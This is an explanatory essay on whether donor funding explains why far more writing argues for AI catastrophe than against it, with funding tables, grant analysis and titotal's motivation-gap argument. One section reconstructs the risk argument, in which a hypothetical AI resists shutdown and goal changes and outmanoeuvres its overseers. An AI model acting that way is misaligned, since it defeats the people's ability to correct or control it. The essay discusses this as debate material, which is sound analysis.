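# Funding and the imbalance between written arguments for and against AI risk

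## What is the imbalance, and what does money have to do with it?

For more than a decade, philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could drive humanity extinct or permanently deprive people of control over their future. A small number of wealthy donors fund much of this work. Skeptics, who think such a catastrophe is very unlikely or the arguments for it are weak, have no obvious similar donors. A recurring complaint is that this difference in funding makes the written debate lopsided, and that outsiders mistake the amount of writing on one side for the strength of its case.

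There are more long, careful texts on the worried side of the debate than on the skeptical side. The worried texts include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and many later works. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of ways everyone might die, states that a "large corpus of writing and communication already exists" on the topic. Skeptical texts tend to be shorter and more scattered. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections, includes a Boing Boing post by the novelist Cory Doctorow and a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge.

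According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), authors worried about AI risk have made their case both in scholarly work and in public, through interviews, blog posts and podcasts. Skeptics have also had press coverage, sometimes extensive, but hardly anyone has developed their position rigorously in a scholarly publication. The paper names one exception, by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in 2022. So skeptics mainly lack a detailed version of their view, with the premises laid out where an opponent can attack them.

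The seven authors tried to supply some of this themselves. They reconstructed three popular objections, rejected two as poorly supported, and doubted four of the five safeguards on which the third relies. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Similarly, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts skeptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and refers to "the objections we face". A committed skeptic would probably have chosen different arguments to reconstruct and worked harder on them, though that doesn't make either paper's analysis wrong.

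The best-known long skeptical text of recent years is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly, like other technologies. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, answered that "the strongest response we can offer their claims is our entire corpus", and then argued against six of the essay's theses individually. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a book and a newsletter, so the difference is one of degree, but few skeptics have published enough to give that answer.

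### The AI risk argument

The most commonly discussed version, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, goes roughly as follows. It is hard to tell a machine exactly what we want, as King Midas learned when his wish turned his food to gold. Whatever final goal a machine ends up with, certain intermediate goals will serve it, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goal unchanged, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that can improve its own design might do so repeatedly, with each improvement making the next one easier, and so pass human ability in a short time. People would then discover that it was not doing what they intended and would try to shut it down or change its goal. It would have reason to resist, and it would probably succeed because it would plan and persuade far better than they do. Nobody could then correct the original mistake.

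Other arguments lead to the same fear. One is that AI could give a small group the expertise to make a weapon of mass destruction, even if the AI only does what its users ask. Swoboda and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Another argument, from a 2021 essay by Alex Flint, assumes very little about how AI works. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises it, highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, and profit-driven, uncoordinated deployment adds to the risk, so prudence demands precaution.

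This variety makes the opposing case harder to write. Showing that runaway self-improvement is implausible damages the first argument but hardly affects Flint's. Steven Pinker's reply to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer is that we should simply not build one, but many worried authors agree and are asking governments to make sure that nobody does. A full rebuttal would have to be long, and someone would have to find the time to write it.

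### Three groups that are not one side

People who worry about AI catastrophe have at least three groups of opponents, whom they sometimes describe as a single camp. Money spent on one group usually does nothing for the others.

Skeptics dispute the argument itself. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a harsher case from the investor Marc Andreessen. In his view, untestable claims are closer to religion than to science, and the machine that the risk argument describes is a contradiction, clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug in its code could derail it. Funding skeptics could mean, for example, a grant that gives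 a philosopher two years to work out whether that contradiction is real.

Present-harms critics think attention belongs on what AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance or job loss. They can hold this view without any opinion on how likely AI is to cause extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) accuses the AI safety community of anti-Blackness and deep ties to eugenics, and whether those charges are true doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. The most common argument from this group is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for that, and even if it were true, it wouldn't refute any step of the argument for AI risk.

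Funders pay for work on the problems that concern them. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $73.5 million to "AI for humanity" across 144 organisations. The paper criticises large public-interest programs of this kind for funding awareness of AI's problems without requiring independent tests of the systems they support. This criticism does not address whether AI might kill everyone. A foundation can spend tens of millions on responsible AI without funding any written argument that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

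Opponents of regulation spend mostly on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by tech executives and investors, had raised over $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One of its targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Its affiliate Think Big spent $326,000 on a single ad against him, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Although the AI safety law had made him a target, the ad was about his past job at the data company Palantir and that company's work on deportations for the immigration agency ICE.

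That was not unusual. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against MAGA, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) likewise found AI-linked groups running ads that never mention the technology. Such ads give viewers no reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. The donors don't necessarily doubt AI's power, either. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave Leading the Future $25 million together with his wife, and Gizmodo quotes him calling AI "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created".

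Some people belong to more than one group. Mitchell also thinks that the focus on extinction takes attention from more important things, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues both that existential risk lacks empirical support and that the real danger is surveillance capitalism and concentrated power. Andreessen is a skeptic who also helps fund the campaign against regulation. He is the strongest case for treating the groups as one, but his donations paid for campaigning, not for his skeptical essays, which he published himself.

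### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI risk work. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, they have given away more than $5 billion to all causes through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and AI safety is one of about a dozen areas in which it makes grants. It has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that movement has heavily influenced the course of AI safety as a field.

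The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 and distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time recommenders. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Manifund's running digest, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), reports that Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026 and supplied close to half of that year's main round. The two best-known sources of AI risk money are therefore less independent of each other than they appear.

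AI ethics foundations, such as the McGovern Foundation and the donors behind the newer initiatives Humanity AI and Current AI, support work on fairness, public benefit and present harms.

AI companies fund both sides of the argument over regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June 2026, "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million on that year's American elections and "pro-safety" groups nearly $28 million, with Anthropic favouring widespread regulation and OpenAI favouring more leeway. Company money also goes to research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has a grant program that covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

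Governments pay for technical research and official reviews of the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies, so a single grant can combine public, corporate and charitable money. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which supports university work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

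### Four claims inside one complaint

"The money has skewed the debate" sounds like one claim. It contains four:

1. Far more money goes to the case for AI catastrophe than to the case against it.
2. That money is the reason why one side has written so much more.
3. The money changed what the paid authors concluded, or what they dared to publish.
4. A reader who goes by the amount of writing will therefore overestimate the danger.

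Funding could be unequal without causing the difference in output. That would be the case if authors worried about AI risk would keep writing at the same rate, in their evenings, after every donor stopped giving. Readers could also see only one side of the argument without money having distorted anyone's conclusions. This would happen if every funded author were honest but the people who would have reached the opposite conclusion had taken jobs elsewhere.

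Grant records can settle whether the money is unequal, if someone sorts them by what each grant pays for. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, found research on a wide range of risks over the whole life of an AI system, much of it unrelated to extinction. A total for "AI safety" therefore overstates the funding for arguments about catastrophe. Records can also understate funding, and Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026. Manifund also warns that many of its own figures are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows. People worried about AI risk reply that the AI industry pays for doubt. That is an objection only to the claim that the money is unequal, and its strength depends on whether companies have paid for skeptical arguments or just for lobbying and attack ads.

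It is harder to establish whether money caused the difference in volume, because people who believe that humanity is in danger have a reason to write about it that their opponents lack, whether or not they are paid. The core of the argument did not depend on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, Steve Omohundro wrote on instrumental goals in 2008 and Bostrom's book came out in 2014, all before the fund existed. The hundreds of later papers may have depended on it. Better evidence would come from cases where the pay changed and the beliefs did not, such as skeptics who received a salary to write at length, or worried authors who lost a grant. Clear cases are rare. Even when the Long-Term Future Fund, an older effective altruist grantmaker, closed in August 2026, its pending applications moved to another fund's first round.

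The third claim is that the money distorted the conclusions. People who make it tend not to distinguish between two effects. Donors may pick people who already hold a view (a selection effect), or payment may change what a person concludes or is willing to say (an influence effect). Only an influence effect would make the claim true. The useful evidence is what the same authors believed before and after they received money, and what happened to grantees who reached conclusions their donors didn't like.

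Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the firms its policy grants might affect. This protects against greed, but greed was never the most likely problem with donors who sincerely fear extinction. Their convictions can put just as much pressure on a grantee. *Whose Safety?* describes the researchers as a community with shared commitments and overlapping funding networks, and with so few large donors in the field, a grantee might well hesitate to offend one. Funders do pay attention to what people say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. That is not the same as punishing a low estimate of AI risk,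 and the claim that funders punish low estimates would need an example.

Whether the volume of writing misleads readers depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that volume is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose donors would have commissioned 100 long reports if AI were dangerous and 90 if it only looked dangerous to them. The ratio is then about 1.1, and a reader who counts reports learns almost nothing, even if each report is honest. If the second number were 10, the count would be a strong sign. Nobody can observe both cases, so evidence about the ratio has to be indirect. It includes older disputes in which one side wrote far more and time has since shown who was right, and the judgments of people who were paid to study both sides without first being asked what they believed.

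## How much money goes to each side?

Donors gave a little over half a billion dollars to AI safety work in 2025 and expect to give more than three times as much in 2026. Both totals are sums of the amounts that Manifund, an open online grants platform, lists in its digest for people seeking funding. The digest covers all AI safety work, including engineering. The amounts below are as of 1 November 2026.

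| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Note on the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025 combines two public grant lists |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No list of its AI grants by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Longview has since deleted the page with the forecast |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit that includes animal welfare |
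| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Forecast from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Includes some work outside AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 2025 is an estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Mostly academic research; 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Small grants to people and new projects |
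| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2026 extends ten months to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| **Sum** | **about $566m** | **about $1.85bn** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so an error in its row would affect the totals more than errors in all the small rows combined.

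### How far to trust the sums

Some money is counted twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety and now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, as it closed, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new organisation that pools several donors' money. The overlaps that can be identified come to about $16 million in 2026, or 1% of the total, which supports Manifund's view that they make little difference. Other overlaps are harder to identify because two advisers could each claim credit for the same gift. Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give, and Coefficient also advises donors other than Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, those other donors supplied over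 $200 million in 2025, across all causes.

Unpublished grants are a bigger problem. Coefficient Giving's public lists showed $287 million for 2026 by the autumn, but its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $352 million in AI commitments in August alone. The lists omit the $160 million grant already mentioned, which went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not named the recipients.

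Commitments also differ from annual spending. The Redwood money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Coefficient counts a grant in the year it commits the money, so its total for a year of large new multi-year grants overstates what grantees have to spend that year.

Sources differ on whether Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is for AI alone. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, and Coefficient's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026) spreads "around $1 billion" over AI and biosecurity. But Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI policy grants, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that Good Ventures alone would supply about $1 billion for AI. In September, Coefficient said that its AI work was on track for over $1 billion, and it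 counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. The September statement is the newest and most specific, so $1 billion is probably a fair figure for AI alone and may be low.

People often confuse this $1 billion with two other sums. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. It has also promised $1 billion for global health in 2026, to charities that GiveWell recommends (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

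In the 2025 row, Manifund's $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund. Coefficient's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines the second fund as covering work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, so some of the $85 million presumably had little to do with AI. Coefficient's own 2025 figure is $351 million, which it describes as technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, without mentioning policy. Its policy team directed over $140 million that year. If that money is separate, Coefficient's AI giving came to about $490 million. The 2025 total for all funders is therefore between $480 million and $650 million.

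The 2026 forecasts for the other funders are uncertain. The total would fall from $1.85 billion to about $1.5 billion if the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it was finalising in June, Longview and Macroscopic repeated their 2025 giving, Astralis stopped at the $60 million it had raised by August, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $25 million. The $25 million figure is also Manifund's, but it comes from Trace, a larger database of grants, while the digest expects $40 million from the fund that year.

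Trace tracks $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with grants going back to 2007, but its data can't show reliably how much money goes to each side. Manifund (2026) warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and that Manifund guessed the totals of funds that don't report theirs, a method it light-heartedly compares to made-up statistics.

Some funding is not counted for either side. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, and the Packard Foundation gave $450,000 over two years to a series of meetings between scientists from different countries, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

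### How quickly the money arrived

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave about $336 million to AI safety up to 2024, roughly 12% of its total giving. It gave about $46 million in 2023. By its own count, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with $1 billion expected in 2026. Part of the increase from 2023 to 2024 probably comes from a broader definition, since the later figures include security and fieldbuilding. The figures for 2024 to 2026 all use the same definition and show a rise of about sixfold.

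In April 2024 titotal (2024), in *Motivation gaps*, cited a figure of half a billion dollars. titotal is a blogger who doubts the AI risk argument, and the number is much higher than Open Philanthropy's $336 million. The two are compatible if the higher one covers the whole field over its whole history. To Open Philanthropy's money one can add:

- about $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
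- about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in 2022
- about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund
- about $55 million in large individual gifts to the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit

That makes $486 million. This total includes a little double counting, because Open Philanthropy also supported the Long-Term Future Fund. Half a billion dollars is a reasonable estimate of everything donors had given by then, but far too high for a single year.

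Critics who say the existing literature is one-sided can't attribute this to a billion-dollar budget, because most of that literature was written before the money arrived. Bostrom, Tegmark and Carlsmith wrote their long texts when the whole field was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much less. Funding for governance work, which pays for most policy writing, was smaller still. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts it at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023.

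The budget will probably keep growing. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments. He says the field is short of people who can find and check projects, not short of money. Coefficient describes its own position similarly and says it is scaling up now partly so that organisations can absorb the new donations when they arrive.

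### How much of it pays for written argument?

Coefficient sorts its grants by field, not by whether the grantee writes, programs or lobbies, so any estimate of how much goes to writing rests on assumptions. The categories still narrow the range of possible figures.

Most of the paid writing is probably on AI policy. Coefficient's policy team funds research and advocacy on American and international policy, basic research on strategy, training for new specialists, and technical tools such as tests of AI models and ways to verify agreements. Some of these grants mainly pay for documents. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which reproduces a Coefficient grant record, lists $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that works on AI standards, computing power governance and international agreements. Other grants pay for software or advocacy salaries. Writing plausibly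 accounts for between 25% and 60% of this funding.

The Opportunities fund is closer to capacity building, which means recruiting and supporting people for the field. Coefficient's call for capacity-building proposals lists training, events, local groups, shared offices, media, websites and career advice. Media and websites are two of the seven items and probably cost less than the others, so 5% to 20% seems a reasonable estimate of their share.

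Most of the rest of the $409 million funds technical research. FAR.AI, a research group, is a typical recipient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the group received over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that one of the main uses is expanding its technical team. Its researchers' papers report experiments. Between 0% and 5% of this kind of funding might support an extended argument about where AI is heading.

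| Part of Coefficient's 2025 total | Amount | Writing, low estimate | Writing, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | $140m | $35m (25%) | $84m (60%) |
| Opportunities fund | $85m | $4m (5%) | $17m (20%) |
| The rest, mostly technical research | $184m | $0 (0%) | $9m (5%) |
| **All** | **$409m** | **$39m (10%)** | **$110m (27%)** |

If the other funders divide their money in roughly the same way, between $55 million and $150 million of the $566 million paid for writing in 2025. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, which would lower the estimate. Jaan Tallinn's priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund would raise it, because they include liability laws, certificates for data centres and off-switches, which need advocates and drafters more than laboratories. The larger uncertainty is in the percentages themselves.

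Most of this writing doesn't argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. A report on who should inspect a data centre, for example, usually assumes the danger and discusses what to do about it. If a tenth to a third of the writing argues that the danger exists, funding for that part is between $5 million and $50 million a year. A middle guess of $20 million would be under 4% of all the money in the table.

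*A genealogy of AI safety* provides a rough check on this range. It sorts events in the field's history by type. The share concerning foundations and strategy, which is where arguments about catastrophe belong, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Six percent of $566 million is $34 million, which is within the range. The check is weak because it counts events, and an event can cost almost nothing, but it doesn't depend on Coefficient's categories.

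The answer can also depend on what counts as writing. Both worried authors and skeptics use Epoch AI's data on computing power, benchmarks and the economics of AI. Epoch AI's new grant is worth about $23 million a year. Counting that grant as funding for arguments would more than double the middle guess, but a dataset contains no conclusion about extinction.

### Paid media

Funders also pay for articles and videos, which reach more people than reports. The Future of Life Institute runs a Digital Media Accelerator for people who make online content about AI safety. The institute asks for content on the industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems and loss of control. It has not published the size of the accelerator's grants. Its eight published 2025 grants total $7 million, including $1 million to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. Even if the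 accelerator also spent $7 million, that would add only about 1% of the table's total.

Coefficient has also paid for videos. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* lists three grants to Kurzgesagt, a popular science YouTube channel, of $2.6 million, $3 million and $1.7 million between December 2021 and May 2023. Kurzgesagt covers subjects from black holes to the immune system, so only a fraction of this can count as money for AI risk.

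Funding for journalism has drawn the angriest criticism. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile and openly partisan commentary, attacks the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Coefficient. Dossier reports that Tarbell pays reporters more than $7,600 on average for each article it supports, and up to $20,000. It also reports that Tarbell places salaried fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and The Guardian for up to two years. Tarbell replies that donors have no say and that an independent panel scores the applications. Dossier answers that choosing which pitches to pay for is already editorial power. That is a fair point about any grantmaker, but it does not show that the articles argue for extinction risk, since an investigation of an AI company's broken safety promises could also qualify for a grant.

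At Tarbell's price of $7,600 each, a thousand articles cost $7.6 million, and the single grant to Resolution would pay for about 21,000. Laboratory research needs computers and engineers who could earn far more at an AI company, whereas an essay needs one person and some months. If a full-time writer costs $200,000 a year, $20 million pays 100 of them for a year. A sum that is small relative to the field's budget can therefore pay for a large share of what the public reads about the subject.

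### Money for skeptics

Manifund describes 25 funders, including a dozen that it leaves out of its main table, and none gives skeptical analysis of AI catastrophe as its purpose. This is limited evidence, because the directory is for people who want AI safety grants, and a foundation for skeptics would not advertise there. But the other large pools of money don't have that purpose either. Foundations have pledged $500 million through Humanity AI to address AI's effects on people and society. AI companies' capital spending goes to data centres, and the super PACs spend their money on elections.

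A skeptic could apply to the existing funders, but their calls for applicants are not very encouraging. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's program for founders, is meant for new organisations that target catastrophic risks, and it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A study concluding that the risk is tiny would be related, but it does not closely fit the program's aim. Coefficient also advertises for grantmakers who are "motivated to work on catastrophic risks", though it asks that they be able to find the best arguments on both sides of a question too.

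The useful comparison is between money set aside for arguing each case, not between salaries. Many skeptics have university salaries, but so do worried academics, and those salaries usually also pay for teaching and other research, unlike a grant for writing one long argument. About $5 million to $50 million a year is set aside for the worried side, and none has been identified for the skeptical side. If some foundation has been quietly giving skeptics $1 million a year, the ratio would still be between 5 to 1 and 50 to 1.

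That gap is much smaller than the usual comparison of $566 million to nothing suggests. A grant to test whether a model follows instructions does not add to the arguments a skeptic must answer. It may even help the skeptic if the tests keep finding no problems.

### The billion-dollar charge

The best-known attempt to add up the money came from a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports her finding that a few donors from effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and described Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest source.

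A total on the order of $1 billion is believable. Open Philanthropy gave $336 million up to 2024 and $351 million in 2025, which makes $687 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had distributed about $152 million by the end of 2025, the FTX Future Fund about $32 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $35 million. Together that is roughly $900 million, though it counts some money twice and includes some grants for other causes. The Future of Life Institute also received a $665 million donation in cryptocurrency in 2021. Whether the total passes $1 billion depends largely on how much of that donation is counted, since any money the institute still holds has not been spent.

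In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to accuse a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing the public's distrust of AI. He pointed to polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. In his view, "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson did not dispute the amount in the reply that Roytburg quotes. The spokesperson said that technological progress has greatly improved human life and that much of the organisation's work supports it. The spokesperson also said that AI has enormous potential but "poses some unprecedented risks", a view shared by people across the political spectrum, and that Open Philanthropy funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks.

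This answers the suggestion that the donors are enemies of technology, but mostly doesn't address the claim about propaganda. The stronger objection to Sacks is that much of the money doesn't pay for writing. Weiss-Blatt's billion covers efforts to study the risk as well as to publicise or reduce it, so it includes experiments that almost nobody outside the field has heard of. On the estimates above, writing of every kind received between 10% and 27% of the money in 2025, and arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe received less than a tenth of the money.

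Inexpensive writing can still be influential, so the budget alone doesn't rule out that the donors created the distrust of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better argument against that idea, which is that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. He offered no survey, but the argument is easy to test. If the donations had created the distrust, Americans who distrust AI should mention extinction often, and should have begun to do so as the money arrived. A comparison between China and the United States cannot show that the donations were responsible, because the two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's grants.

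## How does funding produce more writing on one side?

In April 2024 the skeptical blogger titotal attributed the lopsided debate to a "motivation gap" that exists before any funding. On this account, someone who thinks AI may well kill everybody has an obligation to act, most obviously by warning people, starting organisations, preparing answers to the usual objections and giving money. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny has no such obligation, and though they may be irritated by what they see as other people's mistakes about AI, they probably think climate change, pandemics and poverty matter more and spend their time accordingly.

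Rich people who fear AI also have a reason to pay for warnings, while those who don't fear it rarely think of paying someone to say so. This difference in motivation produces much of the funding, which then widens the gap in writing.

### Dave and Emily

titotal illustrates this with two invented characters. Dave has never thought about whether God exists. Two polite missionaries knock on his door with glossy brochures and well-prepared arguments, and he tells them he will decide once he has heard the other side. He waits for months, but no atheist knocks, because hardly any atheist cares enough to go from door to door. When he looks for atheists online, he finds a forum full of bad memes and complaints about parents. The missionaries have a ready answer to each of the few arguments he finds there. Dave concludes that God is probably real.

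Emily has just left school and is choosing a career. She sees an advertisement from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, and reads its article on AI risk. She then finds more articles, videos, podcasts and a local group of clever, committed people. When she searches for the opposing case, the top result calls the risk bunk, gives no argument and moves on to present harms. Most of the other critics she finds are hostile or careless. She takes their best points to her local group, whose members answer with rebuttals written by full-time professionals, and she goes into AI policy.

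titotal is an atheist and thinks Dave reached the wrong answer, but his point is that Dave's search would have gone much the same way if God did exist. He doesn't claim that the less motivated side is usually right. The people who thought CFCs were destroying the ozone layer cared far more than the people who shrugged, and they were correct. He also admits that the gap doesn't explain why effective altruists settled on AI over other possible catastrophes, and that it only partly explains why so many AI researchers share the fear.

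### What gets a critic to write

If disbelief alone gives people no reason to write, the critics who do write must have some other reason. titotal lists several: moral backlash against a movement they think does harm, political opposition, money, dislike of a particular person, and amusement at strange beliefs. He puts himself mostly in the last group. He would rather debunk the claim that a super-AI could derive general relativity from a blade of grass than the beliefs of committed Trump supporters.

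Critics who think a movement is dangerous write angrily, those in a political fight leave out arguments that help their opponents, and those writing for laughs don't bother to be fair. Critics also care about the truth, but the internet contains so many mistakes that caring about the truth rarely explains why someone would spend months on this one.

Readers can make the imbalance worse by giving hostile criticism more attention than careful criticism, which encourages skeptics to be rude. titotal compares a hostile article by the philosopher Leif Wenar, which drew mass discussion and several replies from effective altruists, with a careful academic paper against the idea of runaway machine intelligence, which drew modest approval and a few comments.

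People who deny climate change are organised and well funded, which seems to contradict the theory, under which they should ignore the issue. titotal argues that climate policy gives them a motive that the science alone would not, because a carbon tax raises bills and a wind turbine spoils a view. He expected the same to happen with AI once regulation began to threaten profits.

### Objections from readers

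One reader objected that critics of AI risk already had motives, because some people in the industry stand to gain enormous sums if fear of extinction never becomes politically powerful. Another replied that this incentive was still small compared with the oil industry's, and that AI executives were openly asking for regulation they hoped to shape. The first reader thought the executives might be asking only because they considered regulation inevitable. The second reader's reply is less convincing now, given what the industry has since spent on elections. The first reader also suggested that paying for a careful essay might be a mistake, because a serious rebuttal draws attention to the danger it rebuts. The super PACs' advertisements, which mostly leave AI out, are consistent with this.

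The philosopher Émile Torres has put a great deal of work into criticising effective altruism but, as titotal notes, is not especially skeptical about AI risk. Torres thinks the movement's dreams of a technological utopia make matters worse. Even extensive criticism of a movement doesn't necessarily rebut its arguments.

The objection that matters most for the role of money is about the early advocates, who wrote at length even though they lost income and reputation by doing so. The reader argued that good work on either side therefore comes from people devoted to getting things right, and that pay has little to do with it. There is support for the claim that the early advocates made sacrifices. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes the AI professor David Krueger as saying that until recently most academics considered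 the field "very fringe". The researcher Naomi Saphra compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

In reply, another reader argued that motivation is necessary for good work but not sufficient. According to a further reply, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, writes rigorous papers on her own research subjects but dismisses the AI safety community in short, hostile comments. If that description is fair, she takes more care when writing in the field where she has her career, which suggests that care depends on time and professional reward as well as character. The early advocates show that strong conviction can substitute for pay. Skeptics are less able to rely on conviction, because people who think a danger is small don't usually feel strongly about it.

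### Selection and influence

Emily's career could involve both selection and influence. Hiring her is a selection effect, since she was already convinced when she went looking for a job, and it gives her forty hours a week to act on her conviction. An influence effect would come later, if after three years in AI policy she decided the danger was small but said nothing because her friends, reputation and rent all depended on the field. titotal thinks this pressure can be unconscious, since few people want to conclude that "my heroes are foolish and all my friends should be fired".

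People who change their minds may also leave. titotal expects this to happen as AI takes up more of effective altruism, because a member who cares mainly about malaria can join a global health agency where everyone shares that priority. The remaining members then agree with one another more, although nobody persuaded or silenced anyone.

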